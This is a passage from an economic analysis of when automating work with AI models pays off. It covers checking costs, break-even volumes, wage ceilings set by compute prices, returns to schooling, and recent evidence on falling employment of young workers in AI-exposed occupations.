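| Share left to the person (ε) | Yearly cost of the system | Total for one firm | Total per firm if 1,000 firms share the system |
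|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,600 | $51,600 | $50,002 |
| 20% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,010 |
| 10% | $40,000 | $50,000 | $10,040 |
| 2% | $1 million | $1,002,000 | $3,000 |
| 1% | $4 million | $4,001,000 | $5,000 |

A firm on its own does best by automating 80% of the work. Automating 98% would cost it ten times as much as using no AI. When a thousand firms share the system, 98% becomes the best choice, but the last 2% still isn't worth paying for.

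This arithmetic assumes that the system can identify which cases to leave to the person. If the person has to check every case to find the bad ones, and checking takes 15% as long as doing the work, the single firm's best total rises from $30,000 to $45,000. If checking takes 70% as long, the firm saves nothing.

Li and colleagues applied their fuller model to 420 tasks that computer vision could help with, such as inspecting products, using a survey of 3,778 people who know the work. For firms acting alone, automation was worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation. The share rose sharply when one system served the whole economy. They expect language models to follow the same pattern. They seem right about the rising cost of accuracy, but a firm that rents a general language model already shares its development cost with millions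 of other customers, so the last column of the table may be a better guide than the one before it.

Such a firm still has to fit the model to its own work. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* calls this customisation the "last mile", which includes reaching the accuracy a particular job needs. The article draws on the 2024 MIT study behind the 23% figure quoted earlier. The study estimates that a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, and that even one with over a million would find the last 15% too expensive to automate. If suppliers sold systems to whole industries at competitive prices, the share worth automating would reach 88%. These estimates use 2022 wages and assume systems built for one purpose. Current general models can read images without special training, so the cost of the last mile has probably fallen a good deal.

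But it has not fallen to zero. Brookings gives the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save at most about $14,000 a year, which is less than the $15,000 a year that the company in the earlier example spent on adopting and testing new model versions. The bakery might not save even that much, because the checks add up to less than a third of one job, and the owner can't cut the wage bill by that amount unless someone is willing to work fewer hours.

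## What changes when a skill can be copied

A thousand firms can share a system that none of them could afford alone, because the cost of building it doesn't rise with the number of firms using it. Schooling works differently. If training one accountant costs K, training n accountants costs n × K, and each accountant's work has to repay its own K. A developer pays a training cost F once, and after that only a marginal cost c for each task. For Q tasks,

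cost with people = h × Q

cost with a model = F + c × Q

where h is the full cost of an accepted task done by a person, including the part of the wage that repays training. In the same way, c covers failed attempts and checking as well as compute. The totals are equal at the break-even volume:

break-even volume = F / (h − c)

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to build, and a task costs $40 when a person does it and $20 when the model does. Each task saves $20, so the model breaks even after 50 million tasks.

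| Tasks done | Cost per task, people | Cost per task, model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $40 | $1,020 |
| 50 million | $40 | $40 |
| 500 million | $40 | $22 |
| 5 billion | $40 | $20.20 |

If each task takes a person an hour, 50 million tasks are a year's work for about 37,000 people, at the 1,350 productive hours a year assumed earlier. A version in service for 16 months would need to replace the work of about 28,000 people throughout.

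The break-even volume also differs between the developer and its customers. A developer that passes half of the saving on to customers earns only $10 a task and needs 100 million tasks to recover the $1 billion. A customer renting an existing model can ignore the $1 billion and count only its own cost of adopting the model.

Cheaper compute does little to lower the break-even volume when most of c is the cost of checking.

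Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. A surgical technique is non-rival because any number of hospitals can use it at once, but a surgeon who has mastered it can work in only one operating theatre at a time. An AI model's mastery of a skill is non-rival, like the technique itself, because copies of the model can work in many places at once.

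### Copying the weights and running them

A model's weights are a file, and copying a file costs almost nothing. Running the copy takes chips, and a chip's capacity, like a surgeon's time, can't be used for two jobs at once. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. If a developer trains on 30,000 chips and each instance needs 30, the same chips can run 1,000 instances. If each instance handles 100 jobs at once, the chips can handle 100,000 jobs at once, and at $2 per chip-hour each job costs 60 cents an hour.

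Developers can also get better results by letting a model compute for longer on each task, but this uses up the same capacity. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that using 100 times as much compute per task cuts the number of copies a developer can run by a factor of 100. The example above would shrink to 1,000 jobs at $60 an hour each. The first systems able to do a job might therefore cost more than the people who already do it.

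Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. If it fell by 71% a year, the rate Zhang and colleagues estimated from marketplace prices, a hundredfold increase in cost would disappear in under four years.

Training once and running many copies also changes what extra spending buys. Epoch AI starts from two assumptions. Running twice as many copies of a model doubles output, and developers can trade training compute T against running compute I while keeping output the same. Together these give

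output = constant × I × T^s

where s measures how much running compute a given increase in training compute saves. Epoch AI's earlier work puts s at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling both kinds of compute then doubles the bill and quadruples the output. With people, spending twice as much on training each of twice as many workers quadruples the training bill, because every worker needs the better training separately.

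The trade-off holds only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, and more training eventually stops helping with a given task. The calculation also assumes prices stay the same as output grows.

### Supply that grows in days

When demand for a human skill jumps, people who already have it earn more because it is scarce. The higher pay draws in more students, but they take years to train. An AI developer can offer a new skill to every customer on the day of release if it has enough chips to serve them. Building more chips and data centres takes longer, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI's effects on the economy, includes the cost of expanding them quickly.

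The supply of checkers is another limit, since people who can judge a piece of work have usually learned to do it themselves. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work and every attempt passes, a profession that switched entirely to checking could produce at most four times as many accepted tasks. If half the attempts pass, it could produce at most twice as many. The number of checkers still grows only as fast as universities and apprenticeships train them.

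### The ceiling on wages

The economist Robin Hanson has studied an extreme case, in which software copies of human brains compete for jobs. In Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, Hanson explains what the wage for each kind of job would be:

wage = cost of running the hardware + (training cost / number of trained copies) + a small premium

The wage is the model's cost per task from the table above, F/Q + c, plus whatever premium is needed to get at least two trained copies to compete. People competing with copies would face the same wage.

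Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from the late 1990s, examines how wages might change as computers get cheaper. People are better than computers at some jobs by a wider margin than at others, and computers take the jobs where that margin is smallest. If a person can do the work of 20 computers in the hardest job that computers do, a person earns 20 times as much as a computer. As computers get cheaper, they move into harder jobs, where it takes more of them to match a person, so wages can rise for a long time. Once people's advantage stops growing, wages fall about as fast as computer prices.

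Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts the ceiling in its simplest form. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute. Then

wage ≤ price of compute × compute needed to do the same work

If an hour of someone's work takes 50 chip-hours to reproduce and a chip-hour costs $2, nobody will pay that person more than $100 an hour. If the price of a chip-hour falls to 20 cents, the wage ceiling falls to $10. The ceiling applies even to work that nobody automates, since an employer facing a higher wage would buy the compute instead.

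Today the ceiling also includes the cost of checking. The software repair from earlier cost about $216 with an engineer and $115 with an agent. Suppose a senior colleague who costs $166 an hour reviews the work in both cases, and also explains the problem to the agent. An engineer who only writes repairs can then cost at most $67 an hour before the agent is cheaper. Free tokens and tools would lower that ceiling by less than $3. Automatic tests that screen out most of the agent's bad attempts brought its cost down to $82, and would lower the ceiling to about $35. For this kind of work, the pay of people who write repairs depends much more on how hard the work is to check than on the price of chips.

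### How scarcity pay disappears

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy that needs many different tasks done together, with machines able to do a growing share of them. People do the rest, and their labor stays scarce until there are enough of them to do as much of each remaining task as machines do of each automated one. The table shows a simple version in which a machine does the work of one person on any task it can do, the tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), and people earn a wage of 1 without machines.

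| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 9 machines per worker | Wage with 18 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises wages at first, because machines make the tasks left to people more valuable. Wages then fall steeply until a worker's wage equals the return on a machine. Doubling the number of machines delays the fall, so the two describe a race between automation and investment. In one simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse and later investment restores them. In the simulations where machines do everything within either five or twenty years, wages collapse and do not recover.

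The wage in the table never falls below 1. Restrepo proves a similar result, that total wages are at least as high as before AI. If a group of workers could earn more by setting up a zone without AGI and producing as before, moving them there would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that is already efficient.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's chapter, consider the benefit to workers much less certain. The economy is already partly automated, so today's workers might be at 4.3 in the table, and a guarantee of 1 would do little to protect them. Restrepo also acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy.

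How suddenly pay falls depends on what holds automation back. Restrepo finds that if compute is scarce, workers move gradually to the tasks that remain. If the obstacle is not knowing how to automate a task, employers adopt each breakthrough at once and pay can change abruptly. Someone whose skill applies to several tasks can move to another when one is automated, but their pay drops once software can do them all.

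### Comparative advantage

David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage suggests that people will always have something to sell. Econlib, an economics website, argued this in May 2026 using the example of a master weaver who is better than the apprentice at everything. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because winding them would take up time the master could spend weaving. Compute is scarce, like the master's time, so AI should be used where it is most productive, leaving the rest of the work to people.

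Suppose a large cluster of chips can read 100 X-rays or handle two consultations with patients in an hour, while a doctor can read four X-rays or handle one consultation. The cluster is faster at both, but in the time each takes to handle one consultation, the cluster could read 50 X-rays and the doctor only four, so the doctor should do the consultations.

A comparative advantage in consultations doesn't guarantee the doctor a high income. If X-ray readings sell for $10 each, the cluster earns $1,000 an hour, and its owner won't switch to consultations for less than $500 each. The doctor can therefore charge up to $500. If chips become so plentiful that an hour on the cluster costs $20, the doctor can charge at most $10. The doctor still has a comparative advantage in consultations, but earns at most $10 an hour.

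Restrepo adds that Ricardo's principle doesn't require AI to specialise. When one trading partner is far larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and its costs set their prices. Econlib accepts that the wage floor drops if compute becomes cheap enough, so the disagreement is about how long compute will stay scarce.

For now it is scarce. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10^21 operations a second for the world's computing capacity and 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. By that measure, all the chips in the world amounted to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. (This is a poor guide to individual tasks, since a chip can do arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the operations a brain needs.)

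Econlib also argues that chips are near their physical limits, with perhaps a 140-fold improvement in density left. That evidence is weak because, by Econlib's own account, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in two years, far more than chip density improved. Much of the improvement can come from better software. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, compared with 45-fold from better hardware.

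They too expect compute growth to slow, and they point to tasks on which large amounts of extra compute brought little improvement. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI score was then 16%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Their argument that a task can be possible to automate for many years before it is worth automating has held up better. They cite the 2024 computer vision study mentioned earlier, which estimated that people would remain the cheaper choice for many vision tasks for decades even if costs halved every year.

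### Work that only people can do

Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks, all necessary, and only one needs a person. If software does the other nine for free, the worker can produce ten times as much, but no more. The worker's time now limits output, and their pay could rise a great deal.

Restrepo replies that as the economy grows, the price of bottleneck work rises until it exceeds the cost of doing the work with compute, however large that cost is, and then someone automates it. People keep only what Restrepo calls supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. Live performance and hospitality might be examples. People could do this work indefinitely, but the ceiling still limits what they earn.

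The argument fails if no amount of compute can replace a person. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since spectators care that a human is struggling. Korinek and Suh discuss jobs that a society might reserve for people, such as priest and judge. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible. Laws that require a doctor's or an engineer's signature have a similar effect, but only while they remain in force.

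In Hanson's model, human labour starts with a 25% share of output. If machines can replace all of that labour, the economy doubles every 18 months and wages fall. If services that only people can provide keep even a 5% share, the economy doubles every 27 months and wages rise with output.

A bottleneck in production raises wages only if labor is the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* notes that the world's supply of compute routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. If AI workers multiply faster than railways, factories and power lines, each worker has less to work with and wages fall. Land and minerals pose the same problem. In a survey of these models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages under full automation could rise or fall, depending partly on how much natural resources matter.

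### When cheaper work means more work

Cheaper work attracts more customers, who may need more workers. Suppose every repair moves from an engineer to an agent. The human time in each repair, including explaining and checking, falls from about 1.3 hours to 0.67, and the cost falls from $216 to $115. Employment on repairs changes by the factor

(old cost / new cost)^ε × (new human time / old human time)

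where ε, the elasticity of demand, measures how strongly customers respond to price. If ε is 0.5, employment falls by about 30%. If it is 2, employment rises by about 80%. It stays level at just over 1, when customers order almost twice as many repairs. The people employed would do different work, because all of their time would go on explaining and checking.

This objection weakens as checking gets faster. If the human time in a repair fell to one minute, customers would have to order 78 times as many repairs to keep the same number of people busy. But rising demand would also use more chips, which would help keep compute scarce and the wage ceiling high.

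### Skill tied to one workplace

Every copy of a model on general sale starts without firm-specific skill, in Becker's sense. An experienced employee has this kind of skill, such as knowing which clients pay late and why the billing system has an odd rule about March.

Each workplace has its own fixed cost and break-even volume. The software firm saves about $102 on each repair before counting the $15,000 a year it spends on adopting and checking new versions, so it breaks even at around 150 repairs a year. A firm with only 30 repairs a year would spend less by keeping its engineer.

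Once a firm has written its knowledge down, though, every copy of an AI system can read it. The skill documents that Yuan and colleagues produced for a cheaper model suggest that passing on knowledge that fits in a text may cost little. Employees might be wary of helping to write theirs down, since their knowledge of the firm helps make them hard to replace. Knowledge they can't easily put into words will protect them for longer.

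### The Human-AI Substitution Principle

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, put several of these costs into one model of a firm's choice between a person and an AI system. The hourly cost of a worker is

human cost = base pay + ½ × Δ × D × skill

where Δ is the price of skill and D is the number of layers of managers above the worker. For an AI system,

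AI cost = T/n + M + ½ × Δ′ × D × capability

T is the training cost expressed as an hourly charge, n is the number of places that use the system, M is the hourly cost of running it, and Δ′ is the price of capability. Each side then gets a risk charge. For people it covers errors, absence and turnover, and for AI it covers unreliability, legal exposure and damage to the firm's reputation. The firm should replace the person when

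AI cost + AI risk charge < human cost + human risk charge

In a firm with four layers of managers, base pay of $20 and a skill price of $5, a worker with a skill level of 4 costs $60 an hour, or $65 with a $5 risk charge. An AI system with the same level of capability, a capability price of $1 and running costs of $2 costs $10 an hour, plus a $30 risk charge and its share of training. If the training cost T is $100,000 an hour, the share is $10 with 10,000 users, and the system is cheaper at $50 an hour. With 1,000 users the share is $100 and the worker is cheaper. The break-even formula, $100,000 / ($65 − $40), shows that the two cost the same at 4,000 users.

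The replacement condition follows from the assumption that a firm picks the cheaper option, so it holds whatever the costs are. The more specific results depend on two further assumptions, which Banerjee and colleagues state but do not prove.

Banerjee and colleagues argue that more skilled people cost more to employ, while the cost of running AI is largely independent of its capability. They cite evidence that each year of schooling raises pay by 8% to 12%, while the price of running models has fallen. Their claim seems right over several years, but at any one time, better models can cost far more to run. In Yuan and colleagues' spreadsheet tests, the stronger model cost about eight times as much per task as the cheaper one. The claim also fits poorly with models that get better answers by computing for longer.

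The model also takes the number of users as given. In the example, the system is too expensive for anybody with 1,000 users and a bargain with 10,000, so each firm's choice depends on how many others use it. A developer can get past this by setting its price as if it already had 10,000 users and losing money until it does, but the model doesn't predict whether that will work.

In Banerjee and colleagues' model, with the AI's capability held fixed, workers above a certain skill level (2.5 in the example) are, surprisingly, exposed to replacement, while those below it are safe. This happens because more skilled workers cost more, but the firm gets the same benefit from a finished task whoever does it. A surgeon may therefore look easier to replace than a porter. Banerjee and colleagues warn against reading the threshold as a ranking of occupations. Comparing workers and AI systems by the cost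 of an accepted task would remove much of the oddity, because work from an AI system that can't do the surgeon's job would never be accepted.

The finding that middle managers may be the most exposed also depends on an assumption. Both managers' pay and the difficulty of replacing them rise towards the top of a firm. Exposure peaks in the middle only if the two rise at the right relative speeds, and the cost equations don't imply that they do.

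Wages are also fixed in this model, so a worker whose pay is above the ceiling loses the task. In Restrepo's economy, that worker may instead keep the job at lower pay or move to another task.

### Few sellers or many

If two developers sell identical models, each can win the other's customers by cutting its price, until the price reaches the marginal cost and neither recovers its training cost. A developer therefore needs a model that customers prefer, or far more customers than its rivals. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each task costs 20 cents to run. The average cost per task is 30 cents for a developer with 10 billion tasks and $1.20 for one with 1 billion. For this reason, industries with high fixed costs and low marginal costs tend to end up with few sellers.

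Higher running costs make it easier for smaller firms to compete, as Forethought points out. If each task costs $2 to run, the average cost per task is $2.10 for the larger developer and $3.00 for the smaller one, so the smaller developer's cost is about 40% higher instead of four times as high. Smaller firms may also catch up in quality. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that each increase in compute produces a smaller gain in ability, so even companies that can expand much faster than their rivals will eventually have little advantage.

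The number of sellers affects workers as well as customers, because the wage ceiling depends on what a developer charges and not directly on what its chips cost. At the prices assumed earlier, an attempted repair costs $1.13 in tokens. A sole seller of coding agents could charge about $50 more than that before the engineer became the cheaper choice, and at that price the engineer's pay would barely change. Competition among sellers lowers the price, which saves employers money and lowers the wage ceiling.

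Freely downloadable models push prices down further. Anyone with chips can run one, so companies that host the same model compete on little besides price and service, which keeps the price close to the cost of running it. The developer has to recover the training cost in some other way, perhaps by selling hosting or other products. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models able to run on a personal computer trail the leading models by less than a year. A developer selling a closed model can therefore charge a high price for a given level of ability for only about that long.

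A model with free weights still costs money to run. Renting eight chips around the clock at $2 an hour each costs about $140,000 a year. If a hosting company charges 20 cents a task, a customer needs about 700,000 tasks a year before running its own copy is cheaper. Forethought expects open models to matter less if good answers need a lot of compute, since the user then pays most of the cost. But nobody can take back weights that people have downloaded, so anyone can keep offering that level of skill for the price of the chips.

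## What wages say about the value of trained skill

If software can supply a skill for little more than the price of chips, the extra pay for that skill should eventually shrink. If it shrinks too far to repay the cost of training, people will stop learning the skill. But published figures for this extra pay compare groups of people who differ in more than their training, so only part of the gap reflects the value of the training.

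### The Mincer equation

Most estimates start from an equation that the economist Jacob Mincer made standard in 1974:

ln(pay) = a + b × S + c × X − d × X² + u

S is years of schooling and X is years of work since leaving school. The constant a is the log pay of someone with neither. The coefficient b is the gain in log pay that goes with one more year of school, for people with equal experience. The c term raises pay with each year of work, and the d term slows that growth until pay peaks and starts to fall. The u term covers everything else that makes people's pay differ, such as talent, luck and choice of employer.

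Mincer fitted the equation to the 1959 earnings of white American men who worked outside farming, and estimated b at 0.107, c at 0.081 and d at 0.0012. By these estimates, one more year of school is associated with 11% more pay, and four more years with 53% more. Pay peaks after c / 2d, or about 34 years of work. Schooling and experience together explained less than a third of the variation in pay.

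The 53% premium is for people with equal experience. At 30, a graduate has worked four years less than someone who left school at 18, and the same coefficients imply a wage only 22% higher for the graduate. By 50 the gap is 48%. The premium for young graduates therefore differs from the premium for all graduates, even if the value of a degree has not changed.

Economists often call b the rate of return on schooling, which is right only if lost pay is the whole cost. A year of study gives up a year's pay w and adds b × w to each later year, a return of b. If teaching costs a further m, then

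return ≈ b × w / (w + m)

For the American degree priced earlier, with $30,000 of forgone earnings and $36,300 of spending on colleges each year, a b of 10% becomes a return to society of about 4.5%. (The true figure is somewhat higher, because pay grows with experience and the 10% applies to the larger amount.)

### Ability, scarcity and licences

The coefficient b includes the effect of training, but also the higher pay that some people would have earned without it, and any extra pay due to a shortage of trained workers or a law that keeps others out.

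A wage premium can come entirely from advantages that workers had before they acquired a skill. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers who used AI chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. The gap was just as large before ChatGPT existed. Earlier research on computers had a similar problem. Alan Krueger reported in 1993 that people who used a computer at work earned considerably more, and a few years later John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke used the same method and found a premium for using a pencil.

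To isolate the effect of schooling, researchers compare people who are alike except for how long they studied. Orley Ashenfelter and Cecilia Rouse compared identical twins in the 1990s and found that an extra year of school was associated with about 9% higher pay. Seth Zimmerman compared Florida students whose grades fell just above and just below the cutoff for a state university. He estimated that students admitted only because they cleared the cutoff earned 22% more eight to fourteen years after high school than they would have otherwise. These studies suggest that ability explains less of the ordinary premium than one might expect, though Zimmerman's result comes from students near the cutoff, and nobody knows how well it applies to others.

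Wage data are also consistent with Spence's idea that a degree mainly signals ability. Damon Clark and Paco Martorell tested this for high-school diplomas by comparing students who narrowly passed a final exam with students who narrowly failed it. The two groups had learned about the same amount, and the diploma itself added little or nothing to pay.

For scarcity, the usual tool is a supply-and-demand equation:

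change in log premium = (change in demand − change in supply) / σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers swap graduates for other workers. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy estimated it at about 1.4 for the United States. At that value, if demand is unchanged, a 10% rise in the relative number of graduates lowers their relative pay by about 7%, even though each graduate is as capable as before. Licensing raises pay instead. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that licensed American workers earned about 18% more than similar unlicensed ones.

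An employer who replaces a licensed worker saves the whole wage. Society saves less, because the part of the wage due to scarcity is a transfer between people, not a payment for training.

### What graduates earn now

In 2024 the median American worker with a bachelor's degree earned about $80,000, compared with about $47,000 for one who had stopped after high school, according to Jaison Abel and Richard Deitz of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They estimate that the degree returns about 12.5% a year, counting only the student's costs and attributing the whole pay gap to the degree. In Britain, the Department for Education reported pay of £42,000 for graduates and £30,500 for non-graduates in the same year, a premium of 38%. The OECD's 2025 report put the average premium across OECD countries at 54% for all kinds of tertiary education.

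A degree costs society $286,000 by graduation. Repaying that over 40 years at 5% takes about $16,700 a year, or roughly half of the $33,000 annual wage gap in America. The degree therefore breaks even if training accounts for about half of the gap, and the twin and admissions studies suggest that it accounts for at least that much.

Some graduates work in jobs that don't require a degree, and some have no job. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports that unemployment among recent US graduates was 5.2% in the New York Fed's latest figures, down from 5.7% at the end of 2025, when the bank described their prospects as worsening. Underemployment, the share of those in work whose jobs don't usually require a degree, is still 42.5%. In Britain in 2024, about 88% of working-age graduates had a job and 68% had a high-skilled one, so a little over a fifth of those in work weren't in high-skilled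 jobs. The British figure covers graduates of all working ages, and people tend to move into graduate jobs as they get older, so the lower share doesn't show that Britain makes better use of graduates' skills. Across the OECD, unemployment was about 5% among graduates aged 25 to 34, compared with about 7% among people who had finished only secondary school.

### The premium that training needs

The annuity formula also gives the smallest wage premium that makes training worth its cost. The table uses the earlier $300,000 example at 5% interest, with 1,800 working hours a year and an untrained wage of $28 an hour.

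| Years the skill goes on paying | Premium needed per year | Per hour | As a share of the untrained wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $17,500 | $9.71 | 35% |
| 20 | $24,100 | $13.37 | 48% |
| 10 | $38,900 | $21.58 | 77% |
| 5 | $69,300 | $38.50 | 138% |

The graduate in that example earned a premium of $12 an hour, or $21,600 a year, which repays the training if the premium lasts about 24 years. To repay the real American degree in ten years, the premium would have to be $37,000 a year. Graduates don't earn that much more than high-school leavers, even if training explains the whole pay gap.

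Nobody knows in advance that a skill will last exactly ten years. A more realistic student thinks there is some chance λ each year that the skill stops paying for good. The same formula still works if we replace the interest rate r with

q = (1 + r) / (1 − λ) − 1

With λ at 2%, the premium needed over a 40-year career rises from $17,500 to $22,900, which is already more than the $21,600 premium. The premium needed is $32,200 at 5% and $50,100 at 10%.

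### Why training can dry up before pay falls

Today's wage for a skill depends on the current supply of trained people and employers' current demand for their work. Someone starting a degree cares about pay from about four years later until retirement. A small rise in the perceived risk that the skill will become obsolete can therefore discourage students even when the wage premium has not changed.

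If students avoid a skill because they expect AI to replace it, and the technology then disappoints, there will be too few trained people and the wage premium will rise. Richard Freeman described cycles like this in the market for engineers in the 1970s, where starting pay attracted or deterred students who entered the market years later. Something similar but milder may have happened in radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. A 2019 survey of Canadian medical students by Bo Gong and colleagues found that about one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice had ruled it out because of anxiety about AI. Hospitals in many countries then struggled to recruit enough radiologists. High pay during such a shortage is evidence that the skill is valuable, but not that enough people are learning it.

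Subsidies, by contrast, lower the wage premium that students need. An American student at a public college bears only about $171,000 of the cost by graduation, so if the training stayed useful for ten years, the student would need a premium of $22,100 a year, well under the current $33,000. Students could sensibly keep enrolling even when the training no longer pays for society as a whole.

A firm that expects software to do a junior's job in two years may skip the hire now to avoid a dismissal later. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, build a small model in which this happens whenever changing the size of the workforce is costly. Hiring can then fall before the software can do the work, and can recover if the software never arrives.

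### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from the records of ADP, which runs payroll for American firms with more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, then tracks employment by age from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. An August 2026 revision uses data through June.

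Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline result is that employment of young workers in the exposed groups is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in other jobs, such as home health care. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

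*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, adds that experienced workers show no comparable gap and that firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI and in those that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers have gained jobs in occupations where the knowledge comes from practice.

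The job losses are large for the workers affected but small relative to the economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample in 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard, and more than half of them worked in exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed workers is about half a percent of all jobs. The losses have been larger for young women than for young men, mostly because more young women work in exposed occupations.

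Base pay has hardly moved, but the expected value of training could still have fallen, because the wage premium is measured only among people who got the job. Suppose a student's chance of getting the $12-an-hour premium fell by 19%, and everyone who missed out earned the untrained wage. The expected premium would drop from $21,600 to about $17,500 a year, the minimum for a 40-year career, even though no graduate had taken a pay cut. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in software.

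Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive. The gaps shrink once they account for education, and some of the divergence started before many people used generative AI. The gaps are also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet, argued that the Federal Reserve's rate rises caused the fall in job ads. *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) showed that ads in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, as the central bank began its fastest rate rises in forty years and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Nearly half of the fall in software and customer service, the two occupations the paper highlights, had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with data protections for companies, came out that August.

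They also explained why a general hiring freeze would appear to single out young workers. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where nobody leaves early, a year without hiring would shrink the 22-to-25 group by a quarter because no new 22-year-olds would arrive. The older groups would stay the same size because younger colleagues would age into them. Ads for junior and senior posts did fall roughly in parallel, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

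*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the payroll team's reply, points out that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Young workers exposed to AI lost ground in both rate-sensitive and other occupations. This is a partial answer because the rate-sensitivity data are coarse and don't distinguish workers by age.

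In their reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also gave up part of their original claim. When they compare workers within the same firm at the same time, which removes the effects of anything that hit the whole firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They accept that other forces probably caused at least some of the earlier decline. AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline, since by then firms had tools they could use. But the August revision weakens the within-firm evidence. After changes to the data processing, those estimates still point the same way but depend more on the choice of specification.

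Later evidence favours the payroll study's interpretation. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. Young exposed workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the later fall isn't just a correction of pandemic over-hiring.

Remote work is another possible cause of young graduates' troubles, perhaps because beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home. Axios quotes New York Fed economists who think it has "meaningfully contributed", though they add that AI may matter more from now on. The payroll gap persists after controlling for remote work.

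Other economists blame a job market in which firms neither hire nor fire much. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds low hiring across industries, including those that employ few young graduates. The information sector, supposedly among the most exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. Economists at the St. Louis Fed haven't settled on an answer. The bank's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) makes a case similar to the Institute's, but its *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment in the bank's district to "AI job demand".

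*The Weakest Link*, a study of all young Canadians, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in their unemployment to weak hiring and very little to layoffs. American payroll data also show fewer hires without more dismissals. But a slow economy produces the same pattern, so we can't tell from it whether AI is responsible.

### Firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger ran a sharper test, checking whether the firms that use AI are the ones that stopped hiring. They studied 281,000 American firms using the LinkedIn profiles of about 66 million workers. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which made up less than 4% of the firms but had 16% of the jobs.

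Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. Six quarters later, it was about 9% lower at the adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment kept growing. The decline was steepest in the occupations most exposed to AI. Tasks that AI could do became less common in the firms' ads for junior jobs but remained in their ads for senior ones.

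Lower hiring accounts for the fall. After 2022, adopters hired about four fewer juniors a quarter than expected from the comparison. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a reduction of about 80%, but they appear to divide by the average for all firms, which is five hires a quarter. Adopters are much larger and hire about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the true cut is probably closer to 25%.

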